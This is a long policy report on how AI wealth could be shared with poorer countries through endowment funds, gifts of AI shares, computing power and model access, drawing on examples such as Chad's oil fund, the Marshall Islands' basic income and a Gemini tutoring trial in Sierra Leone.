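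Timor-Leste's law makes this overspending easy. The government may exceed the limit if it explains to parliament why doing so serves the country's long-term interest, and it has exceeded it in almost every year since 2008–09. Some of the spending was defensible. The country had hardly any infrastructure, and the money gave it a national power grid years earlier than strict saving would have. But the state still collects less than 12% of GDP in domestic revenue, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that reliance on the fund delayed investment in industries that could create jobs.

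Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, lost most of its capital. Phosphate mining gave it one of the world's highest incomes per person in the 1970s, and its trust fund was worth more than A$1 billion around 1990. By 2002 only a small part was left. The fund's managers had bought hotels and office towers, several of which did badly, and Nauru had also put money into a London musical that soon closed. The government covered its deficits by borrowing against the assets, and a spending rule is of little use if a government can do that. In 2004 a lender's receivers took over Nauru's Australian properties, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne.

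Chad tested whether an outsider can enforce such rules. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support a pipeline from Chad's oilfields through Cameroon to the sea, on condition that Chad control how it spent the revenue. A Chadian law from 1999 divided the royalties and dividends:

- 10% went to a fund for future generations.
- 72% went to priority sectors such as health, education and roads.
- 4.5% went to the region that produced the oil.
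- 13.5% went to the general budget.

The money passed through an account in London, and a committee that included civil society members had to approve the spending. These rules did not cover taxes on the oil companies' profits, and those taxes grew quickly once prices rose.

Oil began to flow in 2003. Around the end of 2005, with rebels threatening the government, Chad's parliament abolished the fund for future generations, added security to the priority sectors and more than doubled the share for the general budget. The World Bank suspended $124 million in loans and had the London account blocked. Chad then threatened to stop the flow of oil. The two sides compromised in 2006, but Chad did not keep to the agreement. In September 2008 it repaid what it owed the World Bank for the project, about $66 million, and the Bank withdrew.

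The World Bank had the most influence before construction, when the oil companies wanted its backing and Chad had no other way to get the pipeline. By 2008 the pipeline existed and oil was bringing in more than $1 billion a year, so Chad's $66 million debt gave the Bank almost no influence. A giver that transfers AI shares outright and attaches spending conditions could lose its influence in the same way, because it has little left to withhold once the country owns the shares.

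### Why some rules held

The rules that lasted were hard for one government to change alone, or had a large group of people ready to defend them. Alaska can spend the principal of its fund only by amending its constitution, and hundreds of thousands of residents would notice a smaller dividend. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, gives the example of Canada's public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion. Changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. In the United States, Congress could act alone, and within four years it largely gave up its 1935 plan to build a large reserve for Social Security, the public pension system.

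In Timor-Leste and Chad, the governments that wanted the money could loosen the limits through their own parliaments. Few citizens received money directly from either fund, so few had a personal reason to object. The comparison is imperfect because Norway, Alaska and Canada were already richer and more stable. Even so, a designer can copy the legal obstacle and the direct payment, though not Norway's politics.

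### Endowments that other governments paid for

Several Pacific states have endowments funded largely by foreign governments, and these are the closest existing model for a gift of AI capital. Tuvalu, Australia, New Zealand and Britain set up the Tuvalu Trust Fund in 1987 with about A$27 million. According to its website, the fund was worth 311 million, evidently in Australian dollars, on 3 June 2026. That is more than three times Tuvalu's yearly GDP, based on IMF projections (2025).

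The agreement between the governments protects the capital. The board, on which each member government has a representative, compares the fund's market value with past contributions adjusted for inflation. If the market value is higher, the board can pay the surplus into a separate buffer account, so the donors have a say over what leaves the capital. Tuvalu owns the buffer outright and alone decides when to spend it and on what. The arrangement continued after Britain left in 2004. Neighbouring Niue has a similar fund, with one trustee each from Niue, New Zealand and Australia (Niue International Trust Fund, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

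Tuvalu's success would be expensive to repeat elsewhere. Tuvalu has only about 10,000 people, so the fund comes to roughly A$30,000 per person. Matching that amount for Malawi's 21 million people would take around US$400 billion.

The United States finances larger funds for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands under treaties called compacts of free association. The first compacts gave grants from 1987 to 2003 with little accountability, according to *Compacts of Free Association* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. New terms from 2004 combined supervised grants with yearly contributions to a trust fund for each country. Income from the trust funds was supposed to replace the grants after 2023.

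The original rules nearly defeated that purpose. Normally, each fund could pay out only the previous year's investment income, plus whatever was in a buffer account. After a few bad years, it might hold hundreds of millions of dollars but be unable to pay anything. GAO's *Compacts of Free Association* (2022) simulated thousands of possible market paths and estimated a 36% chance that Micronesia would get nothing in at least one year before fiscal year 2034, and a 12% chance for the Marshall Islands. The expiring grants had paid for 28% of Micronesia's government spending in 2019, so a year without a payment would have meant closing schools or clinics.

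GAO also projected that the income would fall short of the old grants even in ordinary years. The funds were too small to replace them. Micronesia's fund held $381 million in 2014, according to the Trust Fund for the People of the Federated States of Micronesia's *FSM TF FY14 Annual Report* (2015), so a 3% rule would have produced about $11 million a year.

In 2023 the United States agreed to extend its support for 20 years. GAO's *Compacts of Free Association* (2026) puts the total for Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau at more than $6 billion, including new contributions to the trust funds. In exchange, the American military has exclusive access to the islands, which probably explains why the money has been reliable by the standards of American aid. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID. It also included the compacts in its January review of foreign assistance, but officials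 on both sides said the review did not affect that year's funding.

The aid was reliable but not always on time. Funds for the 2024 fiscal year arrived after the year had ended, according to the Pacific Island Times, so the governments could not carry out some of their programmes. Every audit the recipients have had to submit since 2019 has also been late. Many people have left despite the aid. The Marshall Islands lost 20% of its population between 2011 and 2021, as its citizens are allowed to live and work in the United States.

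### A basic income from a trust fund

The Marshall Islands' fund had grown to $1.77 billion by the end of July 2026. It has returned an average of 7.5% a year since 2004, or about 5% after US inflation, according to the Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (2026). For the 2027 fiscal year, its committee approved payments of $62.5 million, about 3.5% of the fund. Roughly half is for citizens, and the rest is for projects on 13 named atolls and islands, including Bikini and Enewetak, where the United States tested nuclear weapons.

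The citizens' half pays for a basic income called Enra, which every Marshallese citizen living in the country can receive. Johnson reported in *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program* that the first quarterly payment, in November 2025, was $201.92, and that 33,119 people had enrolled by then. By March 2026 the payment had fallen to about $160. The fund was releasing a fixed $6.6 million a quarter, according to the Marianas Business Journal. That is enough to pay about 41,000 people $160 each, so the most likely reason for the cut is that thousands more people had signed up. The World Bank then added $1.6 million a quarter to restore the original amount. A scheme should promise a set sum per person only if it has a reserve for late enrolment. Otherwise it should promise a share of a fixed pot.

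In December 2025, the IMF advised the Marshall Islands to replace its basic income, as a priority for keeping public finances sound (IMF, 2025). The payment costs more than 8% of GDP, and its popularity would make it hard for the government to cut if the fund's returns fell. American contributions are due to end after 2027.

The United States and the Marshall Islands still share control of the fund. Angel Demapan, an official of the US Department of the Interior, chairs its committee, which can set conditions before it releases money for particular projects. Marshallese governments have accepted this for two decades, in a relationship that also gives their citizens the right to live in America. A larger country with less to gain might not accept a foreign official as chair of its national fund. Tuvalu's arrangement, in which outsiders help guard the capital but only the government controls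 the buffer, would be easier to accept.

### Shares in AI companies as the gift

The capital in an endowment could be cash, which the fund invests, or shares in AI companies. Shares could partly insure a country whose workers stand to lose income to AI. The Philippines, for instance, has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. Suppose a country holds $1 billion of AI shares and spends 3% a year. If AI takes over much of its office work and the shares triple, its annual spending from the fund rises from $30 million to $90 million. If AI does less than expected and the shares halve, that spending falls to $15 million, but the workers keep their jobs.

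The fund works as insurance only if it holds the companies that profit. AI could displace call-centre workers while competition or free open-weight models hold down the developers' profits. The country would then lose both wages and share value. Yelizarova adds that someone has to pick the right companies early, and that part of the gain may go to firms that quietly automate their own work.

The technology can also succeed while its shareholders do badly. Cisco made much of the equipment behind the early internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Its shares then lost more than 80% of their value and didn't regain their peak until December 2025. But shares can rise just as sharply. The US government got about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 at $20.47 a share, and the price later rose to around $120, according to *Wind of change* by betterthanrandom.

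A fund that needs regular income from volatile AI shares has to sell some of them, because fast-growing AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. To raise $30 million, it must sell 300,000 shares at $100 each, but 600,000 if the price drops to $50. The fund then misses the gain on the shares it sold when the price recovers. A cash buffer worth two or three years of payments would avoid most of these forced sales.

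An ordinary index fund already provides much of the insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) counts eight large technology companies with significant AI activities that together make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A country that spreads its endowment across world markets therefore already owns a good deal of AI stock. A gift made up only of AI shares adds to that exposure but is much riskier. It would make sense for most recipients to sell most of the shares over several years and keep a minority, with countries that depend heavily on outsourced office work keeping more.

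Shares may not bring any influence. The US government's stake in Intel came without a board seat or voting rights. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold special shares with extra votes, so even a large outside investor can't outvote them. A recipient government that wants a say over how AI companies behave in its country should ask for that separately.

Owning shares can also make a government less willing to regulate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake would give the US government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Prospect points out that Norway still issues new oil and gas licences in the Arctic despite its environmental ambitions. A health ministry whose budget depends on one AI company's share price may be slow to investigate that company's products. This is another argument for selling most of the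 shares.

Givers could bypass governments and hand shares to individuals. Russia did something similar after the Soviet Union collapsed, giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova recounts that many people needed money at once and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. A fund that pays people a dividend but does not let them sell their claims protects them from this kind of loss.

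### When another country freezes the assets

Capital held abroad is safe from a finance minister at home, but a foreign government can freeze it. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Afghanistan is a more worrying precedent for a poor country, because few recipients of AI gains are likely to invade a neighbour as Russia did. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank kept in New York. It later moved half of this to a Swiss foundation that was meant to spend it for the benefit of the Afghan people. The foundation paid out nothing in its first two years, although Afghanistan was in a severe economic crisis.

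UN sanctions have frozen assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund since the uprising of 2011. The freeze may have kept the money from rival militias, but it also prevented the fund from managing much of its portfolio. The Security Council did not let it reinvest its frozen cash until January 2025. Venezuela lost access to its gold at the Bank of England after Britain stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as president. In each case the country still owned the assets, but outsiders decided who could act on its behalf.

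Shares in American AI companies would be especially exposed to American sanctions. A country can ask a bank in Singapore or Switzerland to hold them, but the issuing company and the exchange must still obey the sanctions. Spreading the endowment across several countries' companies and bonds reduces this risk. It also reduces the giver's power to threaten the recipient, which the giver may want to keep.

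Both sides can agree on the rules for a crisis while relations are good. The deed could name the body that decides whether a government has lost its authority, perhaps a panel on which the giver has no majority. It could also require the fund to keep paying for clinics or basic incomes through another organisation during the crisis, and to hold any unspent income for the country. No deed can stop a parliament from passing new sanctions, but a clear procedure would make it harder for a giver to quietly freeze the money over a smaller dispute.

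### Who would receive the returns

Public AI wealth funds became a mainstream idea in the United States in 2026. The boldest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. According to a summary of the bill, large AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their shares, worth about $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, enough for more than $1,000 per American.

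The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in June and shows no sign of passing soon, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. The companies or their shareholders might also challenge it in court as unconstitutional. But 69% of Americans in one survey backed transferring half the stock (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

Other American plans are milder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that his company and its main competitors each give 5% of their shares to a national fund. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies. Officials considered placing shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for American children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a fund that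 would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, but does not specify how the fund would be financed. It mostly concerns the United States but states that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder.

Two proposals from campaigners cover more than one country. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the basic income campaign Equal Right, suggests combining shares with levies on AI revenue, chips and training data. Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth, proposes a global dividend that would start with the poorest communities and expand as money came in.

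| Proposal | Where the capital comes from | Who receives the returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Tax of 50% of shares | Americans |
| Altman's suggestion | 5% of shares from each leading company | An American fund |
| White House discussions | Voluntary stakes | The US government or American children |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left open | Citizens, in a plan mostly about the United States |
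| Equal Right's AI Commons Fund | Levies, possibly with shares | Citizens of a state, a country or the world |
| Yelizarova's global dividend | Shares, taxes or charges on firms that automate | Individuals worldwide, the poorest first |

The proposals with political backing in Washington leave foreigners out. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI's wealth must benefit humanity because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, yet his bill pays only Americans. If its annual payout of $350 billion were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43.

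American ownership could even make sharing harder. If the US government held hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares, it would lose money whenever another country taxed those companies, so it would have one more reason to threaten tariffs in response. Foreign governments that want a claim on these funds would do best to press for it before Congress decides who benefits, because voters who already receive a dividend will resist sharing it. If the Sanders fund set aside 1% of its payout for low-income countries, they would get $3.5 billion a year, or about $5 per person, and each American would lose roughly $10.

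## Giving computing power

A country that receives money for AI is likely to spend some of it on computing power, which few countries have at home. A giver can also supply the computing power directly. Research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips that AI runs on. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. In a network of 11,000 African data scientists, only 5% had the computing power they needed for research and 1% had AI chips in their own offices, according to the UN Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*.

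### Four kinds of offer

A donor can install chips and a data centre in the recipient country, or pay for the country's share of a computing pool used by several neighbouring countries. It can also reserve machines in a data centre abroad for a fixed term, or give universities, ministries and start-ups vouchers to spend with a commercial cloud provider.

| Offer | Who owns and operates the machines | Who can switch them off | Whose law covers the data |
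|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the country | The state or a local company, sometimes with a foreign operator | The operator or the local power utility; the giver can withhold parts and updates | The recipient's, plus the operator's home law if it is foreign |
| Share in a regional pool | The member states, usually through an institute in the host country | The host state or the pool's board | The host's, unless a treaty changes this |
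| Reserved capacity abroad | A foreign company or government | The owner or its government | The host country's and the owner's |
| Cloud vouchers | A commercial provider | The provider at any time; the giver by not renewing | The provider's home law and that of the data centre's location |

The recipient's own privacy law usually applies too, but it is hard to enforce against a company abroad. Keeping the machines at home doesn't fully solve this, because a 2018 law lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. A country with reserved capacity abroad could ask for a treaty to protect its data. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, on servers that a treaty between the two countries protects much like an embassy.

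A recipient may also want to be able to cut off foreign AI models itself. In November 2026, Mia Mottley of Barbados said that her government should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If a government had no computing power of its own, cutting off the models would also shut down every service that depended on them.

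### The yearly cost of 1,000 chips

NVIDIA sells the GB300, one of its recent AI chips, in racks of 72. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from an American investment firm, puts the price of an installed rack at $5.68 million, so 1,000 chips cost about $79 million. Keeping them running and replacing them after five years costs about $24 million a year:

- **Replacement:** $15.8 million, a fifth of the purchase price.
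- **Hosting:** $4.4 million for space in a data centre, at Wing VC's rate.
- **Electricity:** $2.8 million. Each chip draws 2.12 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, according to SemiAnalysis, and the example assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- **Staff:** $1 million, assuming 20 people at $50,000 each.

Some hosting fees already include electricity, which would lower the total by up to $2.8 million. The table compares owning the chips with renting them at SemiAnalysis's retail price of $5 an hour.

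| | 20% use | 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| Useful chip-hours a year | 1.75 million | 7.01 million |
| Yearly cost of owning | $24.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Cost per useful hour, owned | $13.69 | $3.42 |
| Yearly cost of renting the same hours | $8.8 million | $35.0 million |

Owning chips becomes cheaper than renting them once they are busy about 55% of the time. The figure is 40% when compared with the cheapest on-demand price at the three largest American cloud companies, which IntuitionLabs puts at $6.88 an hour. Idle chips use less electricity, but this matters little. Even if they used none, owned chips that were busy 20% of the time would cost more than $12 per hour of use.

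If a donor gives the country the chips but leaves it to cover hosting, power and staff, the country pays $8.2 million a year. At 20% use, renting the same hours would cost $8.8 million a year, so the $79 million gift saves the country only $0.6 million a year, or $2.8 million if idle chips used no power. The donor would do better to pay for rented time.

Recipients who rent computing power risk price rises and shortages. In spring 2026 the hourly price of NVIDIA's B200, the generation before the GB300, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist. A $10 million voucher would have bought 4.3 million hours at the start of that period and 2 million at the end. A recipient is safer with a promise of a fixed number of hours on a named type of chip, but the provider still needs to reserve the machines because they can be scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*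 described how hard it was to find a cluster to rent.

Hours are also a better measure of a company's generosity than the face value of its vouchers. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a GB300 costs a very large cloud company less than half the retail price. Vouchers worth $10 million at retail would therefore cost such a company about $4.6 million, unless it had to turn away paying customers to honour them.

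The chips' useful life may be shorter or longer than five years. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median rental price of the oldest group fell 40%, from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Over the same period, the price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. An ageing chip can keep its value for years when demand is strong, but a country can't count on that when it plans a budget.

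### What countries have built, and what has stalled

AI was a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026, according to *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026). Kenya's flagship project shows how hard it is to turn an announcement into a working data centre. Two years earlier, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power and could grow to 1 gigawatt. Kenya's peak electricity demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts. The project had stalled by the time of the summit, reportedly because the companies wanted the government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity every year.

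Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 NVIDIA chips in South Africa first and about 12,000 across five African countries over several years. The largest sums are still mainly pledges. A summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, but the United Nations warned that the source of the money was unclear in several recent AI funding announcements.

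Asian governments have tried several ways to provide computing power. Armenia is getting 50,000 chips as part of a $4 billion private investment, about $80,000 per chip. Uzbekistan is spending $200 million on government data centres with NVIDIA chips and plans a $5 billion data centre with Saudi partners, according to Digital Watch's *Regional Leaders Discuss AI-Ready Digital Infrastructure*. India subsidises the use of privately owned chips, and by late 2025 its programme offered about 38,000 of them at less than a dollar an hour. This is close to a voucher scheme with local providers, and the state doesn't have to guess which chips will still be useful in five years.

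Cheap electricity has attracted less investment than many governments hoped. Lokshin (2026) modelled the cost of computing in 85 countries in the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and sells at world prices, so total costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan had the lowest cost, but it has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. In the model, many of the cheapest producers lose nearly all their export potential because buyers in rich countries don't trust them with data.

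Expensive credit is a bigger handicap than expensive electricity. Lokshin estimates that an operator pays an extra $0.29 per chip-hour if its financing costs are 10 percentage points higher than a large American cloud company's. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest countries. A donor could therefore help a sound local project more by guaranteeing its loans than by subsidising its electricity.

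Delays in getting power are expensive too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, built a financial model of data centres and found that how soon a site gets power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In the example above, storing the chips for a year while engineers finish the grid connection would waste a fifth of their planned life, worth $15.8 million.

### Costs outside the AI budget

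Grigorian (2026), an economist at the Center for Global Development, warns in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that many governments already have too much debt to afford costly AI industrial policies, and often measure the full cost of these policies badly. Grigorian thinks they have more to gain from better governance and from conditions that help businesses use AI. Moody's, the credit rating agency, has also warned that governments could take on fiscal risk by spending on data centres, according to Bove (2026) in *Before AI gains materialize*.

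Much of the cost is easy to overlook because it is lost revenue. India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and cheaper electricity. A discount of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 100-megawatt data centre running around the clock would cost a utility about $44 million a year, and none of that would appear in the budget of the ministry that negotiated the deal. If Carnegie's finding also applies to poorer countries, such discounts may do little to attract investors.

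A data centre may also do little for the people around it. If a foreign company owns the machines and sells the computing time abroad, the host country gets some construction work, some tax and higher demand for electricity. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia, residents have objected to the pace of construction. A recipient that wants computing power for its own universities and ministries needs a contract that reserves a set number of hours for them.

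### Regional pools and the Bridgetown Call

The Barbados summit where Mottley spoke, held on 23 November 2026, ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's report gave no host, size or budget for the pools. A month earlier, Nigeria had proposed that African countries pool their computing resources for work that none could manage alone, according to Whitehead's *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (2026).

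Countries can save money by pooling their chips, because shared chips can be kept busier. If five countries each own 1,000 chips and use them 20% of the time, together they spend about $120 million a year. One pool of 1,250 chips at 80% use would supply the same number of useful hours for about $30 million. The saving shrinks if all the members need the chips at the same time or take years to agree on where to put them.

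Members of a pool also have to agree on how to divide the computing time. An article from Duke University on sharing computing power with the Global South warns that pooling may not reduce inequality if the largest contributors decide who gets access. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, partly addresses this problem. A European Union body allocates half of the machine's time to researchers across Europe, and the countries that helped pay for it share the other half in proportion to their contributions. An African or Caribbean pool could guarantee each member a minimum number of hours, regardless of how much it paid, and divide the rest in proportion to contributions.

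The country that hosts a shared computing pool gains the engineering jobs. It also gains some power over the neighbours that use the pool, because its utility supplies the electricity and its courts have jurisdiction. A treaty could protect the members' data and require the host to give long notice before it withdraws. Two smaller sites in different countries would cost somewhat more, but no single government could then stop the whole service.

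### What American rules allow a giver to offer

Most leading AI chips are American designs, so a giver from almost any country needs to check American export rules. The United States restricted sales of these chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Armenia and Uzbekistan. A rule issued in January 2025 would have capped chip imports for most of the world, but allowed orders without a licence up to the computing power of about 1,700 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. The thousand chips in the example would have exceeded that limit, because each is much more powerful than an H100. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and has relied more on deals with individual countries.

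The controls can still apply after delivery. A government may need American permission before it resells donated chips or moves them to a pool in a neighbouring country. Members of Congress have also proposed requiring chips to report their location. The rules have mostly covered chip shipments rather than remote use, so vouchers and reserved capacity are easier to give than chips.

A ministry that buys AI chips from China still faces a legal risk if it also depends on American suppliers. In guidance issued in May 2025, the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules.

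The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales of American AI abroad. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, servers, data tools, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects priority packages, which can get government support such as loans and guarantees. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

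A package of this kind may suit a country with few engineers, because one group of suppliers is responsible for making everything work together. But a loan has to be repaid, and a country that wants only the chips may have to take an American model and applications too. Recipients should compare the package with separate bids for each part. They have some room to bargain, because China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding their own offers (Dhanani, 2026, *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*).

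### When local machines are worth it

The best argument for local machines is control. A hospital can keep its patients' records in the country, which would avoid one of Ghana's objections to its health deal with the United States. Essential services can keep running if a foreign provider leaves. Local engineers also learn from running and repairing a cluster, though they may learn nearly as much from a small one as from a large one.

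Work on local languages needs less hardware than supporters of large national projects sometimes imply. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable language model for $8 million to $14 million on NVIDIA's H100 chips. That is less than it costs to own the 1,000 chips in the example for a year. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes far fewer resources. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that training a leading model from scratch uses roughly 40,000 times as much energy as adapting an existing model with an efficient method.

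Gifts of computing power are unlikely to help any poor country catch up with the leading developers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The paper observes that a determined state can always build last year's model, which may be good enough for translating health advice or sorting tax records.

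Electricity and water are the main physical limits. The 1,000 chips would use as much electricity in a year as about 31,000 households that each use 50 kilowatt-hours a month. Running them on Bangladesh's grid would emit about 13,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* puts the water use of a similar cluster in the United Arab Emirates at 34 million litres a year. Emissions would be much lower in Kenya because of its geothermal power, but a government may still prefer to connect homes and factories first.

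How much the machines would be used is the hardest thing to predict. The shortage UNDP found suggests demand exists, but data scientists who lack chips may also lack data, a salary or a reliable connection. Even basic information about existing machines is recent. Manouan (2026) describes an interactive map of Africa's AI-ready computers as the first open-source effort to compile such data.

For countries with the least AI capacity, the United Nations suggests combining a small amount of local computing power with cloud services, and the costs support this. One rack of 72 chips with eight staff would cost about $2.1 million a year, or about $4.10 per chip-hour used if the chips are busy 80% of the time. An equal share of the UN's proposed AI fund would give each vulnerable country $11 million a year. The rack would take roughly a fifth of that, while the 1,000-chip cluster would cost more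 than twice as much as the whole share. A country could start with one rack, rent cloud time when it needs more, and buy a second rack only when the first is regularly full.

The giver and the recipient should agree to publish monthly usage figures, because most failures show up in usage or in the budget well before the machines stop.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The chips arrive before the power connection | The giver bought the hardware to meet an announcement date |
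| Use is still below 55% after a year | Too few trained users, or more chips than the country needed |
| Researchers wait for weeks while machines stand idle | Slow approvals, or software that few people can use |
| The next budget has no money for electricity or replacement | The government treated the gift as free |
| One ministry or foreign customer takes most of the hours | The contract reserved nothing for other users |
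| Engineers leave soon after their training | Cloud companies pay several times the public salary |
| Vouchers expire unspent | Users lack data, training or a fast enough connection |

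## Giving access to AI models

A country does not need its own chips to use AI. Anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can use a chatbot hosted in a data centre abroad, often for free. This strengthens the objection that markets already spread access, so a giver may pay for something people would have had anyway.

### What the market already provides

Good evidence supports this objection in middle-income countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a broad assessment of AI in poorer countries, found that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. On average, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States.

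Companies competing hard for users in large markets also give away access on a scale that few aid agencies could afford. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, a subscription that had cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Google gave many customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator, 18 months of a paid Gemini plan.

But companies make such offers where they expect paying customers later, and the offers are temporary. The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go were due to expire in November 2026. A standard subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average income in any low-income country.

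AI use has spread much less in the poorest countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These shares count only internet users, so a lack of internet access can't explain the gap. The figures are 20 months old and cover only ChatGPT. A year later, the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) still put low-income countries' share of global ChatGPT use below 1%, although these countries have about 9% of the world's people.

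Price is only part of the reason, since ChatGPT has a free version. When the World Bank asked firms in the six countries why they did not use AI, they most often said that they knew too little about it and that it cost too much.

The market therefore seems to give office workers in Mumbai or Nairobi enough access to AI, and a donor who bought them subscriptions would mostly be saving them money. The market has not provided enough access in low-income countries, but free accounts alone would probably change little there. Donors can add more by paying for services that companies have little reason to build, such as advice for farmers in a language with few wealthy speakers.

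### Four ways to give access

The simplest gift is a free application, usually a chatbot that a company lets anyone use. A giver can also subsidise the requests that local services send to a hosted model through its programming interface. Under a national licence, a government or donor buys accounts for a whole group, such as all teachers. Estonia began such a programme for upper-secondary schools in the 2025–26 school year, but the World Bank found that government licences for generative AI are rare in poorer countries. The fourth option is an open-weight model, which the recipient runs on its own or rented machines.

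| Form | Cost to the giver | Recipient's control | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free application | Low per user, and later sales may repay it | Very little: the company decides on features, limits and languages | High: the company can end or restrict it at any time |
| Subsidised interface | Rises with use | Local developers design the service and can switch models | High: the provider can block requests and the giver can stop paying |
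| National licence | Up to $240 per person per year at retail prices | Whatever the contract grants | Lower during the contract, high when it ends |
| Open-weight model | Nothing for an existing model, but someone must pay to run it | Nearly full control over the version, the data and any changes | Almost none for the copy, high for money to run it |

Paying for AI by usage can cost hundreds of times less than buying subscriptions. Suppose a million farmers each ask an advice service one question a day, and each exchange uses 2,000 tokens. That adds up to 730 billion tokens a year. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the service would cost $730,000 a year, or 73 cents per farmer. A more capable model at $10 per million tokens would cost $7.3 million. Buying each farmer a $20 monthly subscription would cost $240 million a year, although a government could surely negotiate a discount.

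The interface is cheaper because the giver pays only for what is used, whereas a subscription costs the same even if its owner never logs in. But the giver or the recipient has to pay a team to build the service, check its answers and keep it working.

### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

The most detailed evidence from a low-income country comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools, which Google ran with the education organisation Fab AI in late 2025. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half of the mathematics classrooms to use Gemini for eight weeks. In two of the four weekly periods, pupils in those classrooms shared a device in pairs and used Guided Learning, a mode of Gemini that mostly responds with leading questions and rarely gives solutions. The other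 classrooms continued with their usual lessons.

Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classrooms than in the others, enough to move the median pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because pupils in many of these countries learn so little in a normal year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

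Stronger pupils gained most. The results imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. The overall gain came entirely from grade 8. In grade 7, which had a third of the classrooms, pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it.
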